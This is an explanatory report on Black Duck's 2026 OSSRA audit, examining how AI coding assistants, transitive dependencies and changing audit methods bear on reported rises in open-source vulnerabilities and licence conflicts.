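# The 2026 OSSRA report on AI-written code, open-source security and intellectual property

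## The report, its publisher and the terms needed to read it

The Open Source Security and Risk Analysis (OSSRA) is a yearly report on the open-source code in commercial software. Open-source code is code that its authors publish under a licence letting anyone use, change and redistribute it, usually on conditions. Companies build it into their products because it already handles routine jobs such as reading dates or encrypting traffic. Black Duck, an American software-security company, compiles the OSSRA from audits of commercial software. Many audits accompany a merger or acquisition, where the buyer wants to know what flaws and legal obligations come with the code.

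The 2026 edition, the eleventh, appeared on 25 February 2026. The full web text, Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026), is dated March. A PDF edition, Black Duck's *2026 Open Source Security and Risk Analysis Report* (2026), is dated June and subtitled *Software Governance in the AI Era*. Black Duck's staff audited 947 codebases between November 2024 and October 2025 and compared the results with the previous year's. A codebase is all the code of one product or customer. News coverage was sometimes imprecise about the audit period. For example, SC Media's *Open-source vulnerabilities per codebase surge by 107%* placed the rise in 2024.

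The mean number of known vulnerabilities (publicly recorded security flaws in open-source components) per codebase rose from 280 to 581. The share of codebases with licence conflicts rose from 56% to 68%, the highest in the series. In a separate Black Duck survey, only 24% of organisations reported fully evaluating AI-generated code, which means checking it for security, quality, licensing and intellectual-property problems. The survey figure is based on respondents' accounts of their own organisations, not on code audits.

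### The publisher

Black Duck has worked on this subject since 2002, when it began with software that found open-source code in a product and flagged the risks. Synopsys, a technology company, bought it in 2017. In October 2024 two investment firms, Clearlake and Francisco Partners, bought the Synopsys division that included Black Duck and made the division an independent company under the Black Duck name. Clearlake (2024) valued the deal at up to $2.1 billion.

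The company sells tools for the problems that the OSSRA describes, and the report's closing chapter is a guide to those tools. Black Duck SCA lists the open-source code in a product and checks it for known flaws and licence problems. Polaris combines several kinds of security scanner in one service. Assist gives developers AI-written advice on fixing what the scanners find. Signal uses AI to examine code where coding assistants write it. Black Duck was offering Signal to early customers when the web text came out.

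Black Duck has good reason to count carefully, because companies rely on the same audits when they buy one another. Its commercial interest is more relevant to how it presents the results. When it warns that "surface-level scanning" leaves organisations at a disadvantage, it is also criticising its competitors. Alarm about AI-written code helps Black Duck sell scanning, but its new product plugs into GitHub Copilot and Cursor, two popular coding assistants, so it has little to gain if customers ban them. The report advises organisations to govern the assistants rather than ban them, on the grounds that a ban leads people to use them secretly.

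### One request and the code that comes with it

The following example introduces most of the terms. A developer building a calendar product wants users to be able to type "2 weeks ago" and get the right day. The developer asks a coding assistant, an AI tool that writes or edits code on request, for a function that turns such phrases into dates. The assistant returns twenty lines of Python, one of which imports dateparser, a real open-source library for this job.

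Dateparser needs four other libraries, dateutil, pytz, regex and tzlocal, according to its entry in Debian's large catalogue of free software, *python3-dateparser*. All five are now components of the calendar, meaning pieces of open-source software used inside a larger product. Dateparser is a direct dependency because someone, in this case the assistant, chose it. The other four are transitive dependencies, included only because dateparser needs them. According to Black Duck's analysis, 64% of the components in a typical codebase are transitive.

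The project declares its dependencies in a manifest, a file such as package.json for JavaScript or pom.xml for Java. A package manager, the program that downloads libraries, reads the manifest and fetches dateparser, then whatever dateparser needs. Adding one line to the manifest may therefore bring in five libraries, and the developer may never learn the names of the other four. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components and their versions, is meant to provide that information. The remaining code, including the nineteen lines the assistant wrote around the import, is first-party code, meaning code written by the organisation's own developers or their assistants.

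Every component has its own record of flaws. In Black Duck's JavaScript version of the date example, an assistant might import moment.js, date-fns or dayjs. MITRE's *Inefficient Regular Expression Complexity in moment* (2022) is the official record of a flaw in moment.js, published on 6 July 2022 under the number CVE-2022-31129. (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of security flaws.) INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports in its entry *CVE-2022-31129* (2022) that the time moment takes to read certain date strings grows with the square of their length. Text ten times as long takes roughly a hundred times as long to process, and the delay becomes noticeable above about 10,000 characters. An attacker could tie up a server by submitting extremely long date strings to a product that does not limit their length. Version 2.29.4 of moment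 fixed the problem.

The flaw was in moment before July 2022, but it became a known vulnerability only when someone recorded it. A product's count of known vulnerabilities can therefore rise while its code stays the same. The count also covers only components. If the assistant had written its own date parser with the same weakness, the flaw would be in first-party code, with no CVE number, and the audit wouldn't count it. An assistant can make a product less safe either by importing a flawed component or by writing flawed code itself, but the OSSRA's figure of 581 could include only the imported flaws.

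Each component also has a licence. *Hidden risks of AI and open-source software*, by the Australian law firm MinterEllison, divides open-source licences into permissive and copyleft. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, requires little beyond keeping its notices. Dateparser uses a permissive licence, a version of the BSD licence, according to Arch User Repository's *python-dateparser* (2022). A copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes a derived work to use the same terms and provide the source code. The best-known example is the GNU General Public License (GPL).

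A licence conflict occurs when a component's licence is incompatible with the way a company distributes its product. The calendar's maker would have one if any of the four transitive libraries were under the GPL and the company wanted to sell the calendar with its source code closed. Black Duck also counts a conflict when the licences of two components are incompatible with each other, even if each would be acceptable alone. In either case, the developer could have caused the conflict without choosing the component responsible or knowing about it.

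The assistant might also have written the whole date parser itself, without importing anything. The manifest would then show no new dependency, and the function would look like first-party code. But the assistant's underlying model was trained on public code, and its output can closely match a passage from, say, a GPL-licensed project, without the licence or the author's notice. Black Duck calls this "license laundering". A tool that reads only manifests cannot detect it, but snippet matching can, at least in principle, by comparing fragments of a product's code with a database of open-source code.

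### Coding assistants then and now

The codebases in the 2026 edition were audited while AI coding tools were changing rapidly. GitHub Copilot, the first to reach a mass market, became generally available in June 2022 and was used mostly to complete the line or block that a developer was typing. By the time of the audits, Black Duck was describing a move from autocomplete to the generation of whole functions, in Copilot and in newer tools such as Cursor, Windsurf and Claude Code. Black Duck's main worry about dependencies concerns this newer way of working. A developer who adds a library by hand can consider whether it is necessary and who maintains it, but when the import is part of a larger block of suggested code, the developer is thinking about whether the function works.

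By December 2026 the strongest assistants act as agents that can take a goal, plan the work, edit many files, install packages and run tests. They often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. A developer who delegates such tasks may see an imported package only in the final summary of changes, if at all. Use of coding assistants is close to universal. In June, Mascellino (2026), in *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind*, reported that 97% of development teams used them and that 30% had full governance in place.

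The OSSRA's audits cannot show the effect of these later agents and only partly show the effect of the earlier tools. Black Duck points out that companies had built the audited codebases over years, so much of the code reflects decisions developers made before assistants were common.

### Three accounts of the cause

Black Duck published a launch post alongside the report, and journalists drew on the company's material for their own stories, including Techzine's *AI code undermines control over open source and IP* and IT Security Guru's *AI-Driven Development Fuels Surge in Open Source Vulnerabilities, Black Duck Finds* (2026). Their statements about AI's role differ in strength and subject.

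| Text | What the statement is about | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Black Duck, full report | The challenges in the report as a whole | "not caused by AI coding tools themselves" |
| Black Duck, launch post | Growth in files and components | "directly linked to widespread adoption of AI tools" |
| Techzine | Licence conflicts | "A major cause is the way AI handles source code" |
| IT Security Guru | Security and licensing risk | AI-assisted development "is driving unprecedented increases" |
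| SC Media | Known vulnerabilities | AI is "one of many factors" |

The report's disclaimer is weaker than it looks on its own, because Black Duck blames the scale and speed that the tools enable in the same sentence. If assistants make the scale possible and the scale produces the problems, then assistants are an indirect cause. Other passages of the report present them as a more direct cause. One caption attributes the growth in files to the speed of AI-assisted development and to microservices, which means building a product as many small programs that run separately.

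Black Duck is more careful elsewhere, writing that the counts accelerated in the years when assistants spread but that "correlation is not causation". It lists other factors, including a change in how the maintainers of the Linux operating system's core record its flaws. The correlation is only in timing. None of the report's tables separates codebases by how much of their code an assistant wrote, so readers cannot compare heavy users of AI with light ones.

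Black Duck is less cautious in the launch post. It calls the correlation between AI-assisted development and security risk "stark" and doesn't warn about what a correlation can prove. It does acknowledge that the complexity of supply chains matters as much as the amount of new code. It also reports in the post that roughly 85% of organisations use coding assistants, compared with 67% in the full report.

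Each successive text gives AI a larger role in the rise in licence conflicts. In the full report, Black Duck explains the rise by the number of components: more components bring more licences, and most components come in as transitive dependencies. It treats licence laundering separately, as an emerging challenge, and attributes no share of the increase to it. In the launch post, Black Duck writes that laundering "partly" drives the rise. That claim directly follows the most extreme case in the audit, a codebase with 2,675 conflicts, although the full report traces that case to a large number of components under the Apache licence. Techzine, whose story closely follows the launch post in order and content, then called AI's handling of code "a major cause" and did not mention transitive dependencies. None of the three texts gives a count of conflicts traced to an AI assistant.

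Coverage of the vulnerability figures varied just as widely. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026) didn't mention AI in its headline and began with the growing number of dependencies. SC Media reported Black Duck's view that AI assistants were likely one driver of the growth in code, then asked people outside the company. Saumitra Das, a vice president of engineering at the security company Qualys, attributed the average of 581 vulnerabilities largely to "transitive dependency sprawl, inherited multiple layers deep", and said the increase reflected compounding complexity rather than careless development. Randolph Barr, the security chief of Cequence Security, was more concerned about AI, which he said adds code and dependencies faster than standard review and repair can handle.

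## How the audit finds and counts open source

Any argument about AI's effect on the results depends on how Black Duck's auditors find and count components. A customer hands over its source code and compiled programs, which Black Duck's tools scan. Specialists then review the matches and give the customer a list of components with their licences, known vulnerabilities and other risks, according to Black Duck's *2025 Open Source Security and Risk Analysis Report* (2025). In a description of the process, Black Duck calls the identification "semiautomated". The tools recognise many components outright, but an auditor has to decide when the code contains too little information.

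### Manifests, whole files and compiled code

Black Duck lists four detection methods in the 2026 edition. The simplest is to read the manifests. In the calendar example, a scanner would find dateparser in the manifest and work out its four transitive dependencies. This is fast, but it finds only declared code. Synopsys, Black Duck's former owner, acknowledged that scanning package managers tends to under-report.

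If the developer had instead downloaded moment.js and put the file in a folder without declaring it, the manifest would not list it, but a scanner could still recognise the file. Black Duck's version of this file matching, called CodePrint, compares a customer's files with the KnowledgeBase, the company's database of more than 10 million open-source projects. Basic file matching uses a hash, a short number calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so the scanner only needs to look the number up. Changing one character changes the hash, so a plain hash catches only exact copies. Black Duck does not explain how much editing CodePrint tolerates.

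File matching tends to err in the opposite direction from manifest reading. Open-source projects copy a lot of code from each other, so a file may match several projects, and the tool may pick the wrong one. Synopsys wrote that a human auditor has to verify and correct these matches.

Binary analysis is used when the customer has only the compiled form of a library. Compiling turns readable source code into machine instructions and usually discards the comments and many of the names. Some traces normally survive, such as error messages, version numbers and the names of functions that other programs call. A scanner can use them to match the file to a known library, though an old or unusual build may leave too few traces to identify it.

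The auditors also use a program that flags source code files containing certain predefined terms, then look through those files for open source that the other tools missed. The 2026 edition does not include this step among its four methods.

### Snippet matching

A developer who needs one function may copy only twenty lines of a library. In a data sheet for its audits, Black Duck says that a vulnerability in the library is unlikely to affect such a fragment, but that the library's licence still applies to it. Snippet matching therefore mainly helps find licensing problems, including licence laundering.

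Black Duck's matching algorithm is not public. According to *How an open source software audit works* (Odence, 2021), the company's auditors combine its commercial products with tools it developed for internal use. A published algorithm can still show how this kind of matching works and where it fails. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) described one that teachers already used, through a service called MOSS, to catch plagiarism in programming assignments.

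The program first removes differences that don't matter, such as spaces and capital letters. It then cuts the text into overlapping fragments of a fixed length, *k*, and calculates a hash for each. To save storage space, it slides a window of *w* hashes along the list and keeps only the smallest hash in each window, choosing the rightmost if there is a tie. The hashes it keeps are the document's fingerprint. Two files that share part of a fingerprint almost certainly share some text.

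Take the line `date = now - days`, with fragments of three characters and windows of four hashes. Without spaces, it becomes `date=now-days`, which has eleven fragments: `dat`, `ate`, `te=` and so on, up to `ays`. For a hash simple enough to check by hand, number the letters from 1 to 26, let "=" be 27 and "-" be 28, and add the first character, twice the second and three times the third. The fragment `dat` becomes 4 + 2×1 + 3×20 = 66. The full list is:

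66, 56, 111, 101, 100, 113, 145, 91, 39, 81, 108

The first window contains the hashes 66, 56, 111 and 101, and the program keeps the smallest, 56. The smallest hash in the second window is also 56. The third window contains 111, 101, 100 and 113, so the program keeps 100. After all eight windows, it has kept four of the eleven hashes. The table compares these four with the fingerprints of two edited copies.

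| Line of code | Fingerprint | Hashes shared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| `date = now - days` | 56, 100, 91, 39 | |
| `due = now - days` | 61, 100, 91, 39 | 3 |
| `due = t - n` | 61, 112 | 0 |

Renaming one variable leaves most of the fingerprint intact. Schleimer and colleagues proved that the method always detects a shared passage of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters, which is six here. The shared passage `e=now-days` has ten. Renaming all three variables removes every match, even though the line still does the same calculation.

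To catch copies with renamed variables, the program can replace every variable name with the same letter before matching, as Schleimer and colleagues suggest for software. All three lines then become `V=V-V`, but so does every other line that subtracts one variable from another. To avoid such chance matches, the program has to compare fragments longer than the common idioms of the language, so it misses short copies.

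Rewritten code is harder to detect. If someone replaces the subtraction with a call to a date library, or turns a loop into a single built-in function, the characters differ even after the program has standardised the names. Schleimer and colleagues reported practically no false matches with MOSS, so a match of decent length is good evidence of copying, but the absence of a match is much weaker evidence of original work. The number of snippets an audit finds also depends on the minimum match length, which Black Duck does not publish.

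### Whose software the auditors see

The auditors split the 947 codebases in the 2026 sample into 2,843 projects. The sample includes codebases from 197 mergers and acquisitions. Black Duck doesn't say how many codebases came from those deals, and one deal can involve several, so their share of the sample is unknown. In the 2025 edition, Black Duck said the data came primarily from acquisition targets.

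Acquisition targets are not a random sample of software companies. Black Duck's undated marketing page *Identify and mitigate software risks during M&A due diligence* reports licence conflicts in 86% of codebases from acquisitions and at least one vulnerability in 99%, compared with 68% and 87% for the whole sample in the 2026 edition. The marketing page may be counting deals rather than codebases, which would inflate both figures because a deal with five codebases has five chances to contain a conflict or a vulnerability. If the gap is real, a year with more acquisitions in the sample would show more conflicts even if nobody had changed how they write software.

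Each year's sample also consists largely of different companies, so a year-on-year change mixes changes in software with changes in who ordered an audit. Enterprise software supplied 415 of the codebases, or 44%. Energy and clean technology's representation doubled, while healthcare's fell significantly.

The changing mix of industries probably explains only a small part of the headline results. In the 2026 edition, the share of codebases with licence conflicts ranges from 52% in aerospace and transport to 78% in big data and AI. If a tenth of the sample had moved from the lowest industry to the highest, the overall share would have risen by less than 3 points, but it rose by 12.

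Results for single industries are much less reliable. The 16 industries other than enterprise software average about 33 codebases each, so one codebase can shift an industry's percentage by 3 points. In the 2025 edition, 87% of codebases from computer hardware and semiconductors had high-risk vulnerabilities, the third-highest share of any industry. A year later, 59% had high- or critical-risk ones, the second-lowest share. The drop more likely reflects a different set of customers than a change in the industry. Black Duck attributes the low figure to careful selection of dependencies and long development cycles, but an industry with long development cycles is unlikely to change that much in one year.

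Three other details make the two editions harder to compare:

- Customers can decline the vulnerability part of an audit. In the 2025 edition, 901 of 965 customers' codebases went through it. Black Duck gives no such number for 2026, so the average of 581 vulnerabilities may come from fewer than 947 codebases.
- The KnowledgeBase grew. Black Duck described it as covering 7.8 million components from 31,000 sources in 2025, and more than 10 million projects from 58,000 sources in 2026. A larger database can recognise code that was there all along.
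- Some of the 2026 figures may be old. Both editions have the same ten most common licences, in the same order and with the same ten percentages. That is very unlikely for two separate samples, so Black Duck probably carried the table over. The 64% figure for transitive dependencies is also the same in both.

### Larger submissions and shifting definitions

The largest codebase in the 2026 edition consisted of 50 projects, compared with 21 a year earlier. Very large codebases raise the mean number of files much more than the median. In a sample this size, a single codebase of a million files would raise the mean by more than 1,000 files.

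| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebases | 965 | 947 | −2% |
| Projects | 1,658 | 2,843 | +71% |
| Projects per codebase | 1.72 | 3.00 | +75% |
| Mean files per codebase | 48,415 | 84,499 | +75% |
| Mean files per project | about 28,200 | about 28,100 | 0% |
| "Median" files per codebase | 16,082 | 21,672 | +35% |

The per-project figures come from dividing Black Duck's totals. The company rounds the growth in mean files down to 74%. Files per codebase grew at almost the same rate as projects per codebase, so the average project stayed about the same size.

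One possible reason is that products grew and the auditors split them into more projects of the usual size. Another is that customers more often submitted several products together, which would make the average codebase larger even if no product grew. Black Duck publishes no rule for where one project ends and the next begins, so we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right. The close match may also be partly a coincidence. Black Duck began splitting codebases during 2024, so some codebases from that year may not have been split. If so, 1.72 is too low for a fair comparison.

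The median should be a better guide to the typical product, but its definition is unclear. In the 2025 edition, Black Duck described 16,082 as the number of *open-source* files in an average application. In the 2026 edition, it gives the same number as the median file count per codebase, without limiting it to open source, but one chart description calls it a mean.

The difference in wording could turn the apparent growth into a decline. Black Duck also wrote in the 2025 edition that 70% of the code it scanned came from open source. If the same share held for files in a typical codebase, 16,082 open-source files would imply about 23,000 files in all, and the 2026 figure of 21,672 would be a slight fall. If both figures are counts of the same kind of file, the typical codebase grew by 35%. The second reading is simpler and probably right, but Black Duck never explains the change.

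Longer comparisons have similar problems. Synopsys' *2024 OSSRA report* (2024) put the average number of components per application at 526, but Black Duck's five-year table in the 2026 edition gives about 850 for that report. The increase between the 2024 and 2025 editions is therefore 73% using the original figure and 7% using the later one. The record for licence conflicts is also doubtful. Black Duck now calls 68% of codebases the highest share ever, but its retrospective, *The OSSRA report*, gives 75% for the first edition, in 2015.

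In its retrospective, Black Duck credited package managers with a fourfold increase in files over five years, and wrote that AI "might eventually play a bigger role in our findings". A year later, in the 2026 edition, it attributed a fourfold increase over a largely overlapping five-year period to AI-assisted development and microservices.

### How much open source the manifests miss

Black Duck found 84% of components in the 2026 edition through package managers and manifests, and 16% through what it calls deep analysis, meaning snippet matching, binary analysis and manual review. It does not say which group includes components found by CodePrint, but presumably they are in the 16%. Black Duck (2026) gives the deep analysis share as 17% in the launch post. The difference may come from rounding, since the full report also calls the share "nearly one in six", and a sixth is 16.7%.

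The company presents the 16% as a warning about copied and AI-generated code that ordinary scanners cannot see. The warning would be stronger if that share were rising, but it may have fallen by 7 points. According to a figure quoted for the year before, 77% was inside package managers, which would leave 23% outside, though the two years' measures may not be comparable.

The number of hidden components would also have fallen, from about 210 (23% of the 911 components in the average application) to about 189 (16% of 1,180). Declared components would have risen from about 700 to about 990, so the whole increase would have come through package managers, where a basic scanner can detect it.

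It is unclear whether the measures are comparable, because the full text of the 2025 edition neither gives the 77% figure nor defines it. The 77% in the 2024 edition is a different quantity, the share of scanned code and files that came from open source. The closest data in the 2025 edition is a table of components by package repository. Its nine entries total about 581,000, or roughly three-fifths of the nearly one million components the auditors found. The table omits the main repositories for Python and Ruby, so the share from all package repositories was probably higher, and 77% is plausible. The table may also contain a copying error, since it lists exactly 24,069 components for both pnpm (for JavaScript) and go_mod (for Go).

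In an independent study, *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) mapped direct copying between open-source projects and found that dependency analysis could reveal only 2.43% of it. This does not contradict Black Duck's 84%, because the 2.43% is a share of copies alone, while the 84% is a share of all the components Black Duck found, most of which developers had added through a package manager. If a product had 990 declared components and 190 copied ones, a manifest scanner could miss every copied one and still find 84% of the total.

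Both results support using more than manifests to check for copied code, but they don't show how much copied code escapes every method. Black Duck's 16% is a share of the components its auditors found, so code rewritten beyond recognition isn't counted in either the 16% or the remaining 84%.

### Nothing in the audit labels code as AI-written

None of the detection methods identifies who or what wrote a piece of code. A manifest entry for dateparser looks the same whether a developer or an assistant added it. A snippet match can point to the project the code probably came from, but the text can be identical whether a person pasted it from a website or a model reproduced it from its training data. Black Duck puts both cases in the same category, along with libraries that developers copied into their own folders and components supplied only in compiled form. It does not break down the 16% by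 source.

The hidden share is therefore a poor measure of AI use. When an assistant imports a library in the normal way, the audit counts the component in the 84%. When it reproduces a recognisable passage, the audit counts the match in the 16%. When it writes a new function that resembles nothing in the KnowledgeBase, the audit has no component to count. Heavier use of assistants could raise or lower the hidden share, depending on which of these they do most.

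In late 2025, Black Duck added a scan to its product that finds AI models a company has built into its software, such as one downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The scan does not identify code that a coding assistant wrote. To measure the effect of coding assistants, auditors would need a record of which code the assistants wrote, ideally for the same products over several years. Black Duck recommends that readers keep such records.

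## Why the average number of known vulnerabilities doubled

The mean number of known vulnerabilities per codebase rose from 280 to 581. According to Black Duck's *2026 OSSRA Report* (2026), the 581 includes every copy of a flaw. If the calendar product had the vulnerable version of moment.js in three folders, CVE-2022-31129 would count three times. Black Duck's second mean, which includes each flaw only once per codebase, rose less, from 154 to 237.

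The two measures are easy to confuse because Black Duck used 154 as its headline average in the 2025 edition. Anyone who compares the two editions' headline numbers will conclude that vulnerabilities nearly quadrupled.

### Components, flaws and copies

A codebase's vulnerability count can rise because it contains more components, because each component has more known flaws, or because the same flaws appear in more places. Dividing Black Duck's means by one another gives a rough estimate of each effect.

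| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per codebase | 911 | 1,180 | × 1.30 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities per component | 0.169 | 0.201 | × 1.19 |
| Copies of each distinct vulnerability | 1.82 | 2.45 | × 1.35 |
| All vulnerabilities per codebase | 280 | 581 | × 2.07 |

Multiplying the first three changes, before rounding, gives the last. On a logarithmic scale, the usual way to compare factors that multiply, extra copies account for about 41% of the rise, extra components for 35% and extra flaws per component for 24%. Black Duck mentions duplicated dependencies in passing but leaves them out of its list of drivers, which begins with the growth in components.

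Growth in the number of components explains only part of the increase. If the number of components had stayed at 911 while the other two factors grew as they did, the mean number of known vulnerabilities would still have risen 60%, to about 449. So even if assistants had added every extra component, most of the increase would need another explanation. Assistants may have contributed to the other factors too, for instance by adding the same library to several parts of a product, but that can't be measured from the averages.

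These are ratios of averages, so large codebases dominate them. Suppose one codebase has 10 components and 5 distinct flaws, and another has 1,990 components and 95 flaws. Dividing the average number of flaws by the average number of components gives 0.05 flaws per component, but the codebases' own rates are 0.5 and about 0.05, which average 0.27. The table therefore describes the pooled sample better than it describes a typical codebase. The averages may also cover slightly different sets of codebases, since some customers decline the vulnerability check.

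The number of copies may have grown partly because customers submitted more products together, which would also explain the rise in projects per codebase. A customer that submits three products sharing one old library will have at least three copies of the library's flaws, even if no product contains a duplicate. Dividing by projects instead of codebases gives about 163 vulnerabilities per project in the 2025 edition and 194 in the 2026 edition, a rise of only 19%. Much of the doubling therefore coincides with larger submissions, although the 19% figure probably understates the growth because Black Duck may not have split every codebase into projects in the earlier year.

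### The typical codebase and the heavily burdened ones

The median codebase, the one in the middle when all are ranked by number of known vulnerabilities, had 78, up from 59 a year earlier. This 32% rise is less than a third of the rise in the mean. The share of codebases with at least one vulnerability rose only slightly, from 86% to 87%.

The codebases have a mean of 581 known vulnerabilities but a median of 78, so a minority of codebases hold most of the vulnerabilities. Half the codebases have 78 or fewer, so they contribute at most 39 to the mean. Even if that half had contributed nothing the year before, the other half would account for at least 262 of the rise of 301 in the mean, or 87%.

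The largest codebase had 38,998 vulnerabilities, enough to add about 41 to the mean by itself, but it doesn't explain the doubling because the previous year had a similar outlier, with 34,736. Without the largest codebase in each year, the mean would have risen from about 244 to 540, a slightly steeper increase than the published one. The growth must have come from a wider group of codebases with many vulnerabilities. Black Duck doesn't publish the distribution, so the size of that group is unknown.

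Most of the vulnerabilities come from a very large number of flaws that each affect fewer customers than the ten most widespread ones. Black Duck's counts for those ten add up to 19,372 copies. That is less than 4% of the roughly 550,000 in the whole sample, assuming that all 947 codebases went through the vulnerability check.

In a typical codebase, the number of vulnerabilities grew about as fast as the number of files. Dividing the median vulnerability count by the median file count gives 3.7 per thousand files in the 2025 edition and 3.6 in the 2026 edition, though the two file medians may not measure the same thing. With means instead of medians, the rate rose from 5.8 to 6.9, which again suggests that codebases with many vulnerabilities drove the increase.

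Figures from earlier editions make it harder to link the rise to the spread of AI assistants. The median was 66 in the 2022 edition, 46 in 2024, 59 in 2025 and 78 in 2026. It fell by 30% between the 2022 and 2024 editions, as GitHub Copilot was becoming popular, although Black Duck describes the period up to 2023 as one of steady growth. It has since risen by about 30% a year. A delayed effect of assistants would fit these figures, but so would a change in Black Duck's customers or a growing catalogue of known flaws.

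### More records for the same kernel

The Linux kernel is the clearest case of a count rising while the code stays the same. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and many devices and server products include it. In February 2024 its developers became a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that can issue its own CVE numbers. Black Duck reports 290 kernel CVEs in 2023 and more than 3,500 in 2024. By 2025 the kernel team was issuing more CVE numbers than anyone else, according to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*.

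The developers had previously avoided CVE numbers, which they thought outsiders often assigned badly. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* explains that almost any kernel bug might let an attacker in, and that it is often unclear whether a particular bug could when it is fixed. The developers therefore give a number to any fix they identify as potentially relevant to security. They also warn that many of these CVEs do not matter for a given system, because each system uses only a small part of the kernel's code.

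The team assigned many of the numbers to old bugs. When it reached its 10,000th CVE, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman published a count by the year each bug was fixed. Of the 9,746 numbers that the team had not withdrawn, 4,256 were for bugs fixed between 2019 and 2023, before the team could issue CVE numbers. A device still running a kernel from 2021 could therefore have gained hundreds of known vulnerabilities during 2024 and 2025 without any change to its software.

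Black Duck lists the kernel as one cause of the increase but does not publish how many codebases contain it or how many of the 581 vulnerabilities are kernel flaws. A small share of codebases could account for most of the rise. If 4% of codebases had each gained 2,000 kernel vulnerabilities, the mean number of distinct vulnerabilities would have risen by 80, almost all of the actual rise of 83, while the median would hardly have changed. The 4% is hypothetical, but a gain of 2,000 is plausible, since one codebase in the 2025 edition had 3,548 distinct vulnerabilities.

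The timing weakens this explanation somewhat. The audits for the 2025 edition took place during 2024, so the starting figure of 280 already includes some of the new records. But an auditor would have found few of them in March 2024 and could have found thousands in October 2025.

Kernel counts can also jump for purely administrative reasons. In July 2026 the team published 432 CVEs in two days. According to noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days*, Kroah-Hartman explained that the team had cleared a review backlog from six weeks of conferences and holidays.

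### Old components collect new flaws

A newly published flaw raises a product's count only if the product contains an affected version. Many products do, because developers rarely update the components they have installed. In the 2026 edition, 68% of components were more than two years old, 41% were at least ten versions behind, and only 7% were the latest version.

The median component was 45 months old, up from 42 a year earlier. Counting back from the middle of the audit period dates it to about August 2021, ten months before GitHub Copilot's general release. This doesn't prove that a person chose it, because Black Duck does not define a component's age. If Black Duck counts from the release of that version, an AI assistant could have added a 2021 version in 2024.

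jQuery, a JavaScript library for handling web pages, shows how one old component can produce many vulnerabilities. Going by the version ranges in the 2025 edition, a copy of jQuery 1.11 has six of the ten flaws on Black Duck's 2026 list. Ten copies would add 60 vulnerabilities to a codebase's total. Ten is a realistic number, since the most common jQuery flaw with a CVE number, CVE-2020-11023, appeared 2,594 times in roughly 265 codebases. Updating to version 3.5.0 would remove all six flaws.

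CVE-2020-11023 can let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser when a site passes untrusted HTML to jQuery. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists it among the flaws that attackers are known to have used, so old copies of jQuery are a practical security risk. Black Duck emphasises that jQuery flaws persist even though fixes have long been available. However, the share of codebases affected by each of the six flaws fell by 3 to 5 percentage points between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The share affected by CVE-2020-11023 fell from 33% to 28%.

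Tim Mackey, who heads supply chain risk strategy at Black Duck, told Help Net Security that development teams choose a dependency once and then fail to monitor it for updates, which is one reason fixes wait so long. Updating can also be difficult, because a new version of a library may change how other code has to call it, and another component may need the old version. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that in a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people working on security, 28% gave the risk of breaking something as the main reason for delaying fixes and 22% gave a lack of time. The article's author runs ActiveState, which helped sponsor the survey.

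Some components will never get a fix because their developers have stopped work. Black Duck found components with no development for two years in 93% of codebases. That percentage could be this high even if inactive components were rare, because an average codebase has 1,180 components. If one in 200 were inactive, it would contain about six.

The rise in that measure from 49% in Synopsys' *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis Report* (2024) to 91% in the 2025 edition is also suspicious. Open-source developers are unlikely to have abandoned so many projects in one year. Black Duck changed how it analysed and presented its audits during that year, which is a more likely explanation.

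Poor maintenance makes the count high, but there is little sign that maintenance got much worse. The share of codebases with a component at least ten versions behind was 91% in the 2024 edition, 90% in 2025 and 92% in 2026. There was a larger change in the number of recorded flaws that old components could match.

### Did CVE-2025-27789 spread?

Black Duck found CVE-2025-27789 in 21% of codebases within a year of the flaw's disclosure, and cites this as an example of the "rapid propagation" of new vulnerabilities. But a vulnerability can be in the code long before it is disclosed, as the moment.js flaw was.

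The flaw is in Babel, a tool that translates modern JavaScript into a form that older browsers can run. Babel was already widespread, and in the 2025 edition Black Duck found an older Babel flaw, CVE-2023-45133, in 18% of codebases. When the new flaw was disclosed in 2025, every product containing an affected version immediately had another known vulnerability, even if its developers had installed nothing new.

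To find out whether the vulnerable code spread, Black Duck would need to compare the share of codebases containing affected versions of Babel before and after the flaw was disclosed. It could do this from its old component lists, but it publishes only the share in which auditors recorded the flaw, which was bound to be zero before the disclosure. Some developers probably did add affected versions during the year, but the 21% figure doesn't show how many.

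The same figure is better evidence of how widely developers use the same few popular tools. A single vulnerability reported in Babel left at least a fifth of Black Duck's customers with something to fix. The share may be higher, because auditors who finished their work in late 2024 could not have recorded the vulnerability.

### Severe flaws

Black Duck found high-risk vulnerabilities in 78% of codebases, down from 81%, and critical ones in 44%, down from 48%. It interprets the decline as a sign that teams are fixing the worst problems first, and Mackey gave Help Net Security the same explanation. Monthly CVE totals from the research group Epoch AI offer some support for this. *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows that the number of new records rated high or critical rose by 21% between the year to October 2024 and the year to October 2025, which might have been expected to increase the share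 of affected codebases.

But the declines are small. Even if the codebases were a random sample, the margin of error on the difference between two years would be about 4 points. The declines also follow a large increase. Synopsys (2024) reported high-risk vulnerabilities in 74% of codebases, up 54% from the year before. Another possible cause of the declines is falling use of old versions of jQuery, which accounted for eight of the ten most common high-risk flaws in the 2025 edition. Teams may have replaced jQuery to modernise their websites rather than to improve security.

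The high-risk figure may not have fallen at all. Black Duck's new table labels last year's 81% "high-risk" and compares it with 78%, but in the 2025 edition the 81% was the share of codebases with high- *or* critical-risk vulnerabilities. The 2026 edition also gives this combined share by industry. It is 80% for enterprise software, the largest group, and averages 83% across the other industries. Weighting those others equally gives an overall figure of about 82%. The true figure depends on how many codebases each industry supplied, but the change in wording could easily account for the 3-point fall, though not for the decline in critical flaws.

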